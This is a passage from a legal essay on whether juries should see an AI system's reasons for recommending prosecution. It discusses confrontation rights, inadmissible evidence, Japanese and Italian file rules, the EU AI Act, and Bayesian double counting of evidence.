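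A memo signed by a prosecutor would face the same objection. If a language model wrote the memo, the prosecution could answer that there was no witness to confront, and lower courts have usually accepted that answer for laboratory instruments and breath tests. Roth thinks courts should reject it for at least some accusatory software, because the software lets the state avoid responsibility for an accusation, its output resembles the old private statements, and nobody can judge its reliability while its workings stay hidden. A charging memo resembles those statements more than a breath test does, because the state produces it in private for a prosecution and its conclusion is an accusation.

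But Roth does not propose a general ban on machine evidence. She would let the defence examine the software before trial, run it with different inputs, see its earlier output and, where necessary, read its code. Welton (2024) also disputes some judges' view that confronting a machine is impossible or impractical. Software allows tests that no human witness could undergo. For example, the woman's lawyer could rerun the system without the earlier arrest, but could not make a prosecutor forget the arrest and decide again. On this view, the right of confrontation entitles the defence to test the memo, not to have it excluded.

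Testing works best when the output can be compared with a known correct answer, as when a laboratory checks an instrument on a sample of known concentration. Roth explains in a 2024 chapter that some DNA statistics have no known correct value, so studies can count how often the software wrongly links a person to a sample but cannot establish that the statistic it reports is right. A charging score has the same problem, because comparing it with verdicts would show how well the system predicts juries but not how well it identifies guilty people. Roth would also bar machines from giving decisive testimony on ultimate questions of fact and require a human expert to vouch for their results.

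American federal courts have no special rule for machine-generated evidence. Proposed Rule 707 would hold machine output offered without an expert to the reliability standards for expert testimony, according to the National Law Review's *Decoding Proposed Rule 707* (2025). In a draft note in its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025), the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules acknowledges that machines and human experts may still differ at trial and endorses a jury instruction. But the committee that oversees the federal rules sent the proposal back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now close to shelving the project. Even if the rule were adopted, its reliability test would not settle whether a jury should see a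 charging memo, because a reliable memo can still vouch for guilt or reveal a criminal record.

### Reasons that a jury may not weigh

Prosecutors properly consider things that jurors may not, including some evidence that a judge will exclude however convincing it is. In *Davis v. Mississippi* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a state court's suggestion that fingerprints were trustworthy enough to escape the ban on illegally obtained evidence. A judge may make a ruling like this months after an AI system has read the file. If the system's memo relied on the excluded evidence, showing the memo at trial would bring that evidence back in.

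A criminal record raises a similar difficulty. American federal rules forbid using someone's other offences to show a tendency to commit crime, but allow their use for narrower purposes, such as disproving a claim of mistake. If the prosecution could show that the woman had stolen on the occasion of her earlier arrest, that theft might be admissible as evidence about whether she forgot to pay this time. A judge would hear both sides before deciding whether to admit it, whereas the memo already treats the one arrest as a pattern.

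Other charging reasons concern policy, cost or tactics. *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution* (Andrews and McCants, The New Atlantis, 2026) describes a 2021 case from Albuquerque, New Mexico, in which someone in a car fired shots near a sheriff's deputy. The prosecutor could have charged attempted murder but chose aggravated assault on a peace officer, because intent to kill would have been hard to prove and the assault charge carried a comparable sentence. The indictment included none of this reasoning. Jurors who read the reasoning would have learned that the state had considered a more serious charge, and would have had an idea of the likely punishment.

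The professional standards quoted in *Young* tell prosecutors not to raise issues broader than guilt or innocence, or to predict the consequences of a verdict. Under these rules, little of the pharmacy memo would be fit for a jury:

| What the memo says | Difficulty | How jurors could properly hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence supports a charge | An opinion about charging | They could not |
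| Footage shows her hiding goods and passing the tills without paying | No camera covered the tills | By watching the footage |
| Her account is inconsistent with deliberate concealment | Assumes that she acted deliberately | In argument, which the defence could answer |
| An earlier arrest indicates a pattern | Invites a verdict based on her past | Through evidence of the incident, if a judge allowed it |
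| Prosecution would deter theft | Has no bearing on whether she stole | They could not |
| The score is 78 | An opinion on the whole case | They could not |

Blacking out the improper parts of the justification, as judges do with other documents, would not remove their effect on the recommendation. In the readable model, the earlier arrest took the woman's score over the threshold for prosecution. If the judge blacked out the arrest and left the total, jurors would see a score that partly reflected her record. If the judge corrected the total as well, the system would no longer be recommending prosecution. With a language model, the judge could delete the sentence about the arrest but still wouldn't know how much the arrest had affected the score.

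Prosecutors could instead run the system again on only the admissible evidence. That would remove the influence of the inadmissible evidence, but it would produce a new document written for trial, not the reasons the office acted on. They would also have to run the system again whenever the judge excluded more evidence.

The argument is weaker when a judge sits without a jury. A judge deciding whether to exclude a confession usually has to learn what it says, and courts trust that judge to disregard it if it is excluded.

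### Who answers for the verdict

Even if every statement in a memo were admissible, the memo might make jurors feel that someone else had already settled the case. The US Supreme Court considered a similar risk in *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), where a prosecutor had told jurors considering a death sentence that a higher court would automatically review their decision. The Court overturned the sentence because jurors who believe someone else is responsible may take their own decision less seriously. *Caldwell* concerns the death penalty, so it does not govern a shoplifting trial. But a juror who was unsure whether the woman forgot to pay could also feel less responsible for the verdict after learning that an AI system had processed the whole file and rated the case as strong.

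Prosecutors can also shed responsibility. Roth notes that a New York court in 1953 compared radar speed guns to "push button war", and she suggests that accusing someone may be easier when a machine does it. If the same memo influenced both the charge and the verdict, the prosecutor could hold the system responsible, and the jurors could hold both the prosecutor and the system responsible.

Andrews and McCants argue that AI output cannot supply the authority that a charge needs. In their account, a prosecutor who signs a charge accepts a duty to defend it against legal challenges, explain it on appeal and prove it at trial. A language model's text has no named authority behind it, no record of how the model reached its conclusion and no mechanism for correction. Greater accuracy would not help, they say, because a better imitation of legal reasoning is easier to mistake for a judgment that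 someone takes responsibility for. Institutions that make mistakes can remain legitimate only if they can explain and correct them.

The essay is about charging, but its argument applies more strongly at trial. If a memo cannot give a charge its authority, there is even less reason to let it support a conviction, which requires stronger proof and has more serious consequences.

Part of the argument is too broad. An office that kept the records recommended in the guidelines for the Americas would have an audit trail, though not one that showed which fact produced the recommendation. Andrews and McCants also set conditions for acceptable AI. People must approve its rules, the same facts must always give the same result, prosecutors must be able to reconstruct each decision, and the institution must revise the rules as it learns. A simple weighted sum could meet most of these conditions. Their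 point about responsibility still holds, because a weighted sum could not be held responsible for a wrongful charge.

Another reply is that jurors already rely on DNA analysts and engineers without giving up responsibility for the verdict. But an analyst usually helps with one question, such as whose blood was on a shirt, while a recommendation to prosecute covers the whole case. How often jurors would accept such a recommendation is a factual question. Roth notes that juries may also distrust a machine for no good reason.

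### Withholding by law in Japan and Italy

In many countries, judges read the case file before trial. Germany lets professional judges do so but generally keeps the file from the lay judges who sit with them. Professional judges in Japan and Italy also used to read the file, but both countries later rejected the practice.

Article 256(6) of Japan's Code of Criminal Procedure, enacted in 1948, forbids prosecutors to attach to an indictment anything that might prejudice the judge, or to refer in the indictment to the contents of such material. Under the previous code, prosecutors sent the investigation record along with the indictment, so a judge could know the prosecution's case before the first hearing. The new rule was meant to let the judge start without a view. Japan's Supreme Court enforced it strictly in 1952, when it held a fraud indictment invalid because it mentioned the accused's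 earlier punishments for fraud.

The rule has several exceptions:

- An indictment may mention a previous conviction that forms part of the offence, as in some charges of habitual theft.
- It may quote a document, such as a threatening letter, when the charge would be unclear without it.
- In minor cases that a judge decides on paper, the prosecutor sends the evidence with the request for a fine.
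- Since 2005, judges have been able to hold conferences before trial to settle the issues and the evidence. They hear both sides' claims there and may inspect items to decide whether to admit them.

The protection also weakens once the trial opens. Judges may read witness statements written by investigators if the defence consents, and they decide many cases largely on such documents.

Attaching an AI system's justification to a Japanese indictment would almost certainly break Japan's rule against including material that could prejudice the judge. The rule protects even professional judges, which is evidence against the idea that legal training makes withholding unnecessary. But more than 99 percent of Japanese criminal trials end in conviction, partly because prosecutors drop cases they might lose. A judge who knows this can infer a good deal from the charge alone, even if the AI's reasons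 are withheld.

Italy's 1988 code of criminal procedure divides the case papers into two files. Article 431 lists what goes into the trial judge's file, and under Article 433 the rest stays in the prosecutor's file, which the defence can consult but the trial judge does not receive. The division is meant to make the parties produce their evidence in front of the judge, mainly by questioning witnesses, so that the verdict does not depend on statements collected in private.

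The trial file still contains some results of the investigation: records of steps that nobody can repeat, testimony that another judge took early because the witness might later be unavailable, and physical evidence. It also includes the accused's criminal record, which a Japanese prosecutor usually may not mention in an indictment. The two sides can agree to add other papers. At trial, lawyers may use an earlier statement to challenge a witness who changes their story, and the judge may treat it as proof if someone threatened or bribed the witness. The accused can give up the protection by choosing an abbreviated trial, where the judge decides the case from the investigation file and, for most offences, cuts the sentence by a third after a conviction.

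Italian courts and lawmakers have disagreed about how strictly to separate the files. In 1992, the Constitutional Court allowed much more of the prosecutor's material to count as evidence. Parliament responded in 1999 by amending Article 111 of the Constitution to require that evidence in criminal trials be formed through adversarial argument.

Italy also limits what the trial judge learns about the decision to send a case to trial. In serious cases, another judge first holds a preliminary hearing. If that judge ends the case, they must give reasons in the ruling. If they send it to trial, the order states the charge and briefly lists the sources of evidence, but it does not explain why the judge found them sufficient. Italian lawyers usually say the reasons are left out to avoid influencing the trial judge. An AI justification would supply the explanation that the order omits.

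## The case for showing the justification

The argument for showing the justification is that if software helped the state choose one person out of many to prosecute, the people who decide guilt should know how, because they are the last ones who can stop the case before a conviction. By the time any witness testifies, the defendant may already have lost a job or spent months in custody. Japan and Italy take the opposite approach and keep the state's reasons from the trial judge so that the verdict will depend on what happens in court.

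Hardly anyone has argued specifically that the judge or jury at trial should see an AI system's reasons for recommending prosecution. The writers who come closest want defendants, lawyers or reviewing judges to understand AI systems, and most of them write about bail, sentencing or laboratory evidence. Their arguments would have to be extended to a jury deciding guilt. The same objection applies to each extension, which is that the prosecution could give the justification to the defence, and the accused's lawyer could show jurors any part of it that helps.

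### Checking how the state chose its case

In *Duncan v. Louisiana* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court described the right to a jury as a safeguard against corrupt or overzealous prosecutors. Jurors are a weaker safeguard if they do not know why the prosecutor brought the case. In the pharmacy case, a juror who saw the readable model's printout could work out that an old arrest that led nowhere had tipped the recommendation towards prosecution. A juror who read the language model's memo and then watched the footage would notice that the memo described something no camera recorded. Either discovery could make the juror examine the rest of the evidence more closely.

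American law gives this argument some support. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the prosecution had withheld evidence, much of it about an informant who might have committed the crime himself. The Court reasoned partly that the defence could have used this evidence to attack the thoroughness and good faith of the investigation. Jurors may therefore consider how carefully the state settled on the accused. If the police followed a system's recommendation and never checked the woman's phone for the call she described, her jury might reasonably want to know.

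The judge, not the jury, decides whether a prosecutor had an improper motive. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Armstrong* (1996) that selective prosecution, such as charging people because of their race, is not a defence to the charge itself, so the accused must ask the judge to dismiss the case. A jury that found an improper reason in a memo could only acquit someone who might be guilty, or convict without addressing the impropriety.

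Showing the memo to every jury would also hurt some defendants. Suppose an office charges a hundred people on an AI system's advice, and jurors would spot a serious flaw in ten of the memos. Disclosure would help those ten defendants but give the other ninety juries an extra argument for conviction. Some of those ninety memos would have flaws that no reader could see, because a system's stated reasons may not be its real ones. If the defence received all hundred memos instead, its lawyers could show juries the ten with visible flaws and withhold the rest.

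Lawyers are also better placed than jurors to find the flaws. The nonexistent authority in the English case of the 11-year-old came to light because the boy's lawyers looked for it, and judges forbid jurors to do their own research. Disclosure to the defence depends on a competent lawyer with enough time, which many defendants lack, but jurors could not make up for that because they cannot rerun the system, call a witness or ask for the prompt.

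### Glass boxes and fair trials

*The Right to a Glass Box* (Garrett and Rudin, 2024) makes the fullest legal argument for readable AI in criminal cases. Garrett is a law professor and Rudin is a computer scientist, both at Duke University. They use "glass box" to mean a system whose calculation a person can follow, as with the printout in the pharmacy case. They argue that the norm should be AI that "all lawyers, judges, and jurors" can fully understand, and that the government should have to justify any departure from it.

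Judges have often accepted secret or unreadable systems on the assumption that these are more accurate. Garrett and Rudin call this a myth, at least for data that fits in a table, such as ages and numbers of convictions. On such data, most modern methods are about equally accurate. They give the example of COMPAS, a commercial program for predicting reoffending that reportedly uses up to 137 inputs. Researchers matched its accuracy with a rule that predicts rearrest within two years for three groups:

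- anyone with more than three prior crimes
- men aged 18 to 20
- anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior crimes.

One theory of why simple models can predict rearrest about as well as complex ones is that chance has a large influence on who is rearrested. Many different models then predict about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

The claim probably covers a model that forecasts convictions from the entries on a form, but it does not clearly cover a system that reads police reports. Garrett and Rudin accept that neural networks are the best technique for raw data such as images and large bodies of text. They answer that even these networks can be built so that people can see part of how they reach a result. A bird-identification system from 2019 was as accurate as comparable black-box systems and showed which features it had relied on, such as a woodpecker's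 red cap. Doing the same for a whole police report, with its conflicting accounts of what someone intended, would be much harder.

Garrett and Rudin's other argument about accuracy is that a black box can hide errors in the data, which arise because police officers and clerks do not keep records with statistical analysis in mind. They describe a man whom police arrested on a warrant that a court had recalled months earlier. Nobody had updated the police database. A readable system at least lets someone see that it counted the warrant. Disclosure can also expose faults in the software. In New York, a federal judge ordered the medical examiner's office to disclose the code of its DNA software. The disclosure raised concerns about the software's accuracy, and the office later stopped using it. An outside review of a breath-test machine's code in New Jersey also found significant errors. Specialists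 found these problems by studying the code, which a jury could not have done during a trial.

On fair trial rights, Garrett and Rudin write mainly about the defence. *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) requires American prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the accused, including material that undermines a prosecution witness. If nobody can read how a system reached its result, prosecutors have nothing useful to disclose, and the defence lawyer has no basis for questioning the expert who presents that result. These are strong reasons to give the accused a readable justification. They also support explaining an AI analysis to jurors when the prosecution relies on it as evidence. But a charging recommendation is not evidence, so these reasons don't support showing one to a jury.

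Garrett and Rudin would probably also disapprove of giving jurors an explanation that a second program had added to a black-box score. They consider such explanations inappropriate in criminal justice. Different techniques often produce conflicting explanations of the same decision, and the explanations tend to be wrong in close cases, where people most need them. Even a wrong explanation can give the black box more authority.

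Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025) similarly argue, in their opinion piece *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System*, that a system's logic should be intelligible to the decision makers it advises and the people it affects. The eleven researchers, from universities and scientific bodies, compare an opaque system to an accuser whom the defendant cannot face. They call for a clear description of how the system turns its data into an output and why its developers chose those factors and weights, though not necessarily for publication of the code. They also want everyone involved in a case to be told whenever an AI result contributed to a decision.

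A charging system advises the prosecutor and affects the accused, so on this principle both should understand it. The system advises a juror only if the court decides to show the juror its advice. The principle then requires the advice to be clear, but it doesn't determine whether the juror should have received it. Moore and colleagues are mostly concerned with bail, sentencing and parole, where judges use a prediction for the decision it was meant to inform. They warn even those judges that a risk tool treats a defendant as a member of a group with similar records and uses no other information about the person. At trial, the jury has to decide the facts about the individual.

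### What jurors may imagine

A more practical argument is that jurors will find out about the AI anyway. They may have read that prosecutors use it, or a detective may testify that software found the crucial clip. If the judge says nothing more, jurors may imagine a machine that examined everything and concluded that the accused was guilty. The real justification could be less impressive. A juror in the pharmacy case might learn that the system had added up a handful of weights and could not consider whether the woman forgot to pay.

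Jurors do speculate about what courts keep from them. In *Jury Room Ruminations on Forbidden Topics* (2001), Shari Diamond and Neil Vidmar studied recordings of real civil juries in Arizona and found that jurors often talked about insurance, which courts try to keep out of trials. But civil jurors have an obvious reason to wonder who will pay, and criminal jurors may be less curious about how a prosecutor's office works.

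There is also some evidence that a bare conclusion misleads people. Moore and colleagues cite research in which mock jurors who saw labels such as "high risk" greatly overestimated the probabilities behind them. They recommend giving a specific figure and explaining what it measures and how uncertain it is. "The system recommended prosecution" is a similar label, because a juror cannot tell from it whether the system was forecasting a conviction or assessing guilt. Jurors who hear that sentence should probably also be told what it means. But the research concerned different ways of presenting a risk, so it does not show that jurors do better with an explained recommendation than with no recommendation.

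Reasons could also make jurors trust a machine more, as Garrett and Rudin fear. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work suggesting that, for some decisions, an explanation may lower observers' trust. The argument holds only if explanations usually lower trust.

If only the defence received the justification, the woman's lawyer could not show jurors that the memo was wrong about the tills without revealing that a machine had recommended charging her. The lawyer might reasonably decide that the correction was not worth the risk. But routine disclosure would take away that choice, and jurors would hear about the recommendation even in cases where they would never have thought of it.

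### Reasons as a condition of state power

Some arguments for explanation do not depend on catching errors. Kiel Brennan-Marquez, Henderson's co-author on role-reversibility, made one in *Plausible Cause* (2017), an article about the American requirement of probable cause for searches and arrests. Courts have traditionally made police explain why the facts they observed pointed to a crime, which also helped ensure that police searched roughly the right people and places. Powerful software can be accurate without giving an explanation. Suppose a program predicted which houses contained illegal drugs and was right nine times out of ten, but nobody could say how it chose them. If probable cause required only a high enough probability, police could search every house on the list.

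Brennan-Marquez argues that police should still have to give an explanation that a judge can examine. Judges have to protect other legal and constitutional values besides accuracy, so a prediction can inform a judge's decision but cannot replace the explanation. For example, a judge could not tell from the program's success rate whether it had chosen houses based on the residents' religion.

A conviction is a far greater use of power than a search, so jurors may need an explanation even more than a judge authorising a search does. The prosecutor already has to give them one, by presenting evidence of what the accused did and explaining why it proves the offence. If the prosecutor could offer only a score, the case would fail. The explanation that Brennan-Marquez wants is most likely to be missing earlier, when a judge authorises a search or an arrest, or when a court decides whether there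 is enough evidence for a trial. An AI system's reasons could be useful to the judge at those stages without going to the jury.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues look at when the law demands explanations and what these must contain. Their group of lawyers, computer scientists and cognitive scientists concluded that an explanation should show how far a particular input influenced a decision. It should answer at least one of these questions:

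- What were the main factors in the decision?
- Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
- Why did two similar cases have different outcomes, or two different cases the same one?

One of their examples is checking that race played no part in a criminal prosecution. A list of factors may not be enough, because a system can infer race from other data. An investigator could change the suspect's race and rerun the system, as Pulvino and colleagues did. Doshi-Velez and colleagues would similarly judge explanations by how well they predict a system's output after small changes to the case.

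Jurors cannot run that test, and they have no second case to compare with the first. Some discrimination shows up only in statistics covering many decisions. The defence could run the test, commission the statistics and take the results to a judge.

Doshi-Velez and colleagues also identify three conditions under which society expects an explanation. The decision must affect someone other than the person who made it, there must be some value in knowing whether it was wrong, and there must be some reason to suspect a mistake. A criminal charge meets the first condition, and usually the second. Whether it meets the third depends on the case. There may be reason to suspect a mistake if, for example, the office gave the system an irrelevant fact or charged only one of two people who did the same thing. Suspicion can also arise when a powerful decision maker has an incentive to misuse its position.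 An advocate of routine disclosure could say that this is always true of prosecutors, who decide in private and want to win.

For now, Doshi-Velez and colleagues would hold AI to much the same standard as people. If the law would require a person to explain a decision, officials should not be able to avoid explaining it by using a machine. This principle gives less support to showing the AI's reasons at trial, because a human prosecutor does not have to tell the jury why the office brought the charge, and an office that used AI would not have to either.

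The advocate's best answer is that some reasons for not requiring people to explain their decisions do not apply to software. Explaining takes up a professional's time, and people who must explain themselves may change their decisions under social pressure. A developer can build a system to save its inputs and outputs, and social pressure does not affect it. Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that such differences may eventually justify demanding more of machines than of people. But these differences only make an explanation easier to obtain. They do not resolve the concerns about vouching and inadmissible evidence, which are the main reasons for keeping the explanation from a jury.

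### The European Union's AI Act

European law now contains a limited right to an explanation. The AI Act's preamble, quoted in Timelex's *Understanding the impact of the AI act for Law Enforcement*, warns that AI used in law enforcement could hamper the right to a fair trial, the rights of the defence and the presumption of innocence if it is not sufficiently transparent, explainable and documented. The Act therefore classes certain uses as high-risk and attaches duties to them. Its definition of law enforcement includes prosecution.

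One of these uses is evaluating the reliability of evidence during an investigation or prosecution. The European Commission's draft examples, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Law Enforcement*, include software that assesses witnesses by checking whether their statements are consistent and fit the verified facts. None of the examples is a system that recommends charges. The pharmacy memo would probably count because it rejects the woman's account as inconsistent with other evidence. Software that only sorts or indexes documents would usually escape the stricter rules.

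The Act has a separate category for AI intended to help a judicial authority interpret facts or apply the law. A system meant only to advise prosecutors might therefore fall outside it, even if a judge later read the output. The draft examples in the AI Act Service Desk's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* include a program that drafts judgments, but not a prosecutor's recommendation that reaches a judge.

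The EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, watch for automation bias and disregard their advice. An organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to competent, trained people. In a prosecutor's office, that means the staff who receive the recommendation, and the Act gives jurors no role in this oversight.

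The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. The decision must be based on a high-risk AI system's output and have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that made the decision must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. National law may restrict the right, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide it. A defendant could use it to ask how AI influenced a charge, but the article does not require anyone to give the answer to the trial court.

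Most of these duties have yet to take effect. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, shortly before the rules for high-risk systems were due to start. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, late technical standards and a need for more guidance contributed to the delay. The dates that matter for prosecutors and courts are now:

| Date | What applies |
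|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, apart from provisions with their own dates |
| 2 December 2027 | Classification, design and oversight rules for high-risk uses in law enforcement and justice |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including those already in use |

The right to an explanation appears to have applied since August 2026, because Article 113, which sets the starting dates, does not postpone it. But the right depends on the system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying these systems do not apply until December 2027. A prosecutor's office that received a request today could argue that the right does not yet cover its software.

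### Courts that already read the state's reasons

Several countries let the people who decide guilt read much of the state's reasoning. If trials in those countries are fair, then people who have read that reasoning can still reach a fair verdict. The Netherlands has no juries, and its professional judges study the case file before the hearing. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1926, Dutch courts have been able to rely on second-hand accounts of what a witness said, so a police record of an interview often replaces the witness's testimony in court. The file may also contain a police summary that explains how the accused became a suspect.

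Other features of the Dutch system make this easier to defend. The accused's lawyer can read the file too, and can ask for further investigation. The judges must give reasons for a conviction, so a higher court can see what they relied on. The accused can usually appeal to judges who consider the facts again. English and American juries do not give reasons, so no one could tell from a verdict whether an AI system's memo had persuaded them.

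France comes closer to showing a jury the case for prosecution. An investigating judge prepares the most serious cases and sends the accused to trial with a written decision that must set out the evidence on both sides. At the start of a jury trial, the presiding judge summarises the charges and the evidence from this decision, without expressing an opinion on guilt. The presiding judge keeps the decision during deliberations, but the rest of the file stays outside the room. Courts of five professional judges, which have tried many serious crimes since 2023, deliberate with the entire file.

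French jurors learn why a judge thought the case should go to trial. But French law requires that judge to look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt, and the presiding judge must present both. The pharmacy memo left out the woman's receipt. France's example supports showing jurors a balanced account of the evidence, but offers little support for showing them a prosecutor's memo or a score.

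The European Court of Human Rights has considered whether a document setting out the case for prosecution can help the accused understand a jury's verdict. In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), a Belgian jury had convicted a man of murder without giving reasons. The prosecution had read out a long indictment at the start of the trial, and the judge had put written questions to the jury. The Court found that neither the indictment nor the questions explained to the man why the jury had convicted him, partly because the indictment did not say which evidence counted against him personally. A fuller account might have helped. However, the Court noted that an indictment can explain only so much, because it comes before the hearings on which jurors must base their verdict. An AI system's justification for prosecution would have the same limit.

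Police, prosecutors and courts in Shanghai share a software system called "206", named after 6 February 2017, when China's central authorities gave the city the task of developing it. The system checks whether a case contains the kinds of evidence expected for that offence and flags defects or contradictions. Its stated aim is to prevent wrongful convictions by applying the same standards of evidence from the investigation onwards. A judge who sees that a confession conflicts with the forensic report has learned something useful, and may learn it sooner this way than by reading hundreds of pages.

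The system shows how a court might come to see an AI assessment that had already influenced the charge, although these checks are not a reasoned recommendation to prosecute. If the software failed to detect a problem at the police station, it may fail again in court, so showing the judge its output is not an independent check. A defence lawyer with the same output and the means to test it could provide one.

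## Whether the justification adds anything to the trial evidence

When a court and an AI system assess the same evidence, their agreement supports guilt less than it seems to. A juror in the pharmacy case who finds the footage convincing, and then learns that the system recommended prosecution, may feel there are now two reasons to convict. If the system relied on a description of that footage, the juror is counting the same evidence twice. Probability theory can show how far this mistake might move a juror, and when a recommendation does add something.

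### Counting the same evidence twice

Bayes' rule describes how a rational person should change their beliefs in response to new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 3 to 1 that someone is guilty mean three chances of guilt for every chance of innocence, or a probability of 75 percent. Friedman's *A presumption of innocence, not of even odds* gives the rule in its simplest form: the odds after the evidence equal the odds before it (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the accused is guilty than if they are innocent. A ratio above 1 raises the odds of guilt, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

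For a juror who hears the trial evidence and then sees a recommendation, the rule becomes:

odds of guilt after trial = prior odds × likelihood ratio of the trial evidence × likelihood ratio of the recommendation given that evidence

The last term compares the probability of the recommendation if the woman is guilty with its probability if she is innocent, given the same trial evidence. Suppose the system was given only evidence that the jury also sees. It then has no other information about what was in her mind, so the same footage, receipt and statements make a recommendation equally probable whether she stole or forgot, and the ratio is 1. Variation between a language model's runs doesn't change the ratio, because it is unrelated to her guilt. The ratio is also still 1 if the jury hears evidence that the system wasn't given, such as her testimony.

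Suppose a juror starts with odds of guilt of 1 to 4, or 20 percent, and the trial evidence is 12 times as probable if the defendant stole as if she forgot. The odds rise to 3 to 1, or 75 percent, which is too low to convict. The recommendation should not change these odds. But a juror who mistakes it for independent evidence and gives it a likelihood ratio of 4 reaches 12 to 1, or 92 percent. If the juror then gives the prosecutor's agreement another ratio of 4, the odds rise to 48 to 1, or 98 percent, without any new evidence.

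The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) describes a similar mistake in the English trial of Sally Clark, whose two baby sons had died. A paediatrician put the chance of one sudden infant death in a family like hers at 1 in 8,543, then squared that to get 1 in 73 million for two. This is valid only if the deaths were independent, but genes or home conditions may put both children in a family at risk. The jury convicted Clark of murder, and an appeal court later reversed the conviction. A recommendation based entirely on the trial evidence is even less independent of that evidence than the two deaths were of each other.

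### When a recommendation carries information

The last ratio can differ from 1 if the system read something that the jury did not. Suppose the police file contains a second guard's statement that the woman looked around before hiding the goods, and the jury never hears it. Among cases with the same trial evidence, statements like this might lead the system to recommend prosecution in 90 percent of the guilty ones and 45 percent of the innocent ones. The recommendation would have a ratio of 2, and the odds of guilt should rise from 3:1 to 6:1.

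The jury could not work out that ratio without knowing what the system had read. If the second guard's evidence is admissible, jurors should hear it directly, and the recommendation's ratio then goes back to 1. If the judge has excluded it, jurors should not hear it through the recommendation either.

A system might also weigh the same evidence better than people do. This could help a juror who has misjudged the evidence, though not one who has already weighed it correctly. For example, a juror might give the evidence a ratio of 12 when a better analysis would give it 30, or 6. A juror with good grounds for trusting the system should then replace the 12 with the system's figure, not multiply the two. With a ratio of 30 the chance of guilt is 88 percent, and with a ratio of 6 it is 60 percent. The system could recommend prosecution in either case, so the juror can't tell from the recommendation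 alone whether 12 is too high or too low.

The readable model's forecast of a conviction and the language model's score look more precise, but neither is a probability of guilt from a system known to judge evidence better than people. If a score of 78 were such a probability, it would give a juror who was 95 percent sure of guilt a reason to become less sure. It would help the defence, since 78 percent falls short of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

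Some of a system's apparent skill may come from having extra information. Software trained on thousands of theft cases might reflect how often distracted shoppers walk out without paying. Jurors might find that figure useful, but an expert witness could give it to them and answer questions about where it came from.

A juror also learns little from a recommendation to prosecute if the system makes one in nearly every case. Suppose that, in cases with the same trial evidence, it recommends prosecution for 95 percent of guilty people and 90 percent of innocent ones. The ratio is 95 divided by 90, or about 1.06, which raises the juror's estimate of the chance of guilt from 75 percent to 76. Rates like these are plausible, given the language model's measured lean towards prosecution. A recommendation against prosecution from the same system would be much more informative. The system would make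 one for 5 percent of guilty people and 10 percent of innocent ones, a ratio of one half, which would lower the estimate from 75 percent to 60.

Even the small ratio of 1.06 falls to 1 if the office prosecutes only when the system recommends it, because every case that reaches trial then has a recommendation behind it, whether the accused is guilty or innocent. A juror who knew this rule could infer the recommendation from the fact that there was a trial.

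### A suspect found by searching a database

A justification might show that nobody suspected the accused until a computer search produced their name. Statisticians and lawyers have argued, mainly in DNA cases, over whether this weakens the evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John Puckett. Police compared traces from a 1972 attack with a database of 338,000 DNA profiles, and only his matched. An expert testified that about 1 in 1.1 million Caucasian men would have that profile. The defence's expert, Bicka Barlow, multiplied this probability by the size of the database and got roughly one third. That is about the chance that a database of that size would produce a match even if everyone in it were innocent.

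Barlow followed a recommendation in *The Evaluation of Forensic DNA Evidence*, a 1996 report by the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. The Council compared a database search to repeatedly tossing 20 coins. Twenty heads on the first attempt would suggest that the coins were biased, but with enough attempts the same result would probably occur by chance. In 1992, the Council had recommended a stricter rule, under which a match from a search would be used only to justify testing other parts of the suspect's DNA, and the jury would hear only the statistics from those further tests.

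In *Evaluating DNA Profile Evidence When the Suspect Is Identified Through a Database*, Balding and Donnelly (1996) replied that a court has to decide whether one particular person left the traces, not whether anyone in the database did. If that person is innocent, the chance that he would match is the same however many other people the laboratory tested. The other tests also eliminate some alternative suspects, so the DNA evidence is slightly stronger after a search. They imagined a database of everyone on earth, in which a single match would be conclusive, barring laboratory error. Multiplying the match probability by the size of the database would make that match seem worthless.

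The Council accepted that a search of the whole population would settle the matter. Donnelly and Friedman (1999), in *DNA Database Searches and the Legal Consumption of Scientific Evidence*, answered that the Council's formula cannot produce this result, because it always gives a match less weight as the database grows. They added that a suspect about to take a DNA test would have an odd incentive to demand a search of every available database, because if he alone matched, he could argue that the failure to find anyone else had weakened the case against him.

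Even so, the Council's method and its critics' method give the same final odds when someone carries each of them through. Take the Puckett figures and suppose, for simplicity, that 2 million men outside the database could also have left the traces, and that every man was equally likely to have done so before the test:

| | National Research Council | Balding, Donnelly and Friedman |
|---|---|---|
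| Question | Did someone in the database leave the traces? | Did this man leave the traces? |
| Prior odds | 338,000 to 2 million, or about 0.17 to 1 | About 1 to 2.3 million |
| Likelihood ratio | About 3.3 | About 1.3 million |
| Odds after the match | 0.55 to 1 | 0.55 to 1 |

Odds of 0.55 to 1 are a probability of about 35 percent. Jurors go wrong when they combine figures from different columns. An expert usually gives them only a statistic for the match, and they supply the prior odds themselves. If they apply the Council's ratio of 3.3 to this one man, they will treat a powerful match as almost worthless. If they hear "1 in 1.1 million" and forget how low the prior odds were, they will think he is almost certainly guilty.

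Balding and Donnelly are right about the strength of the match. But the Council has good reason to be cautious, because on these figures the match alone would leave a 65 percent chance that the traces came from somebody else.

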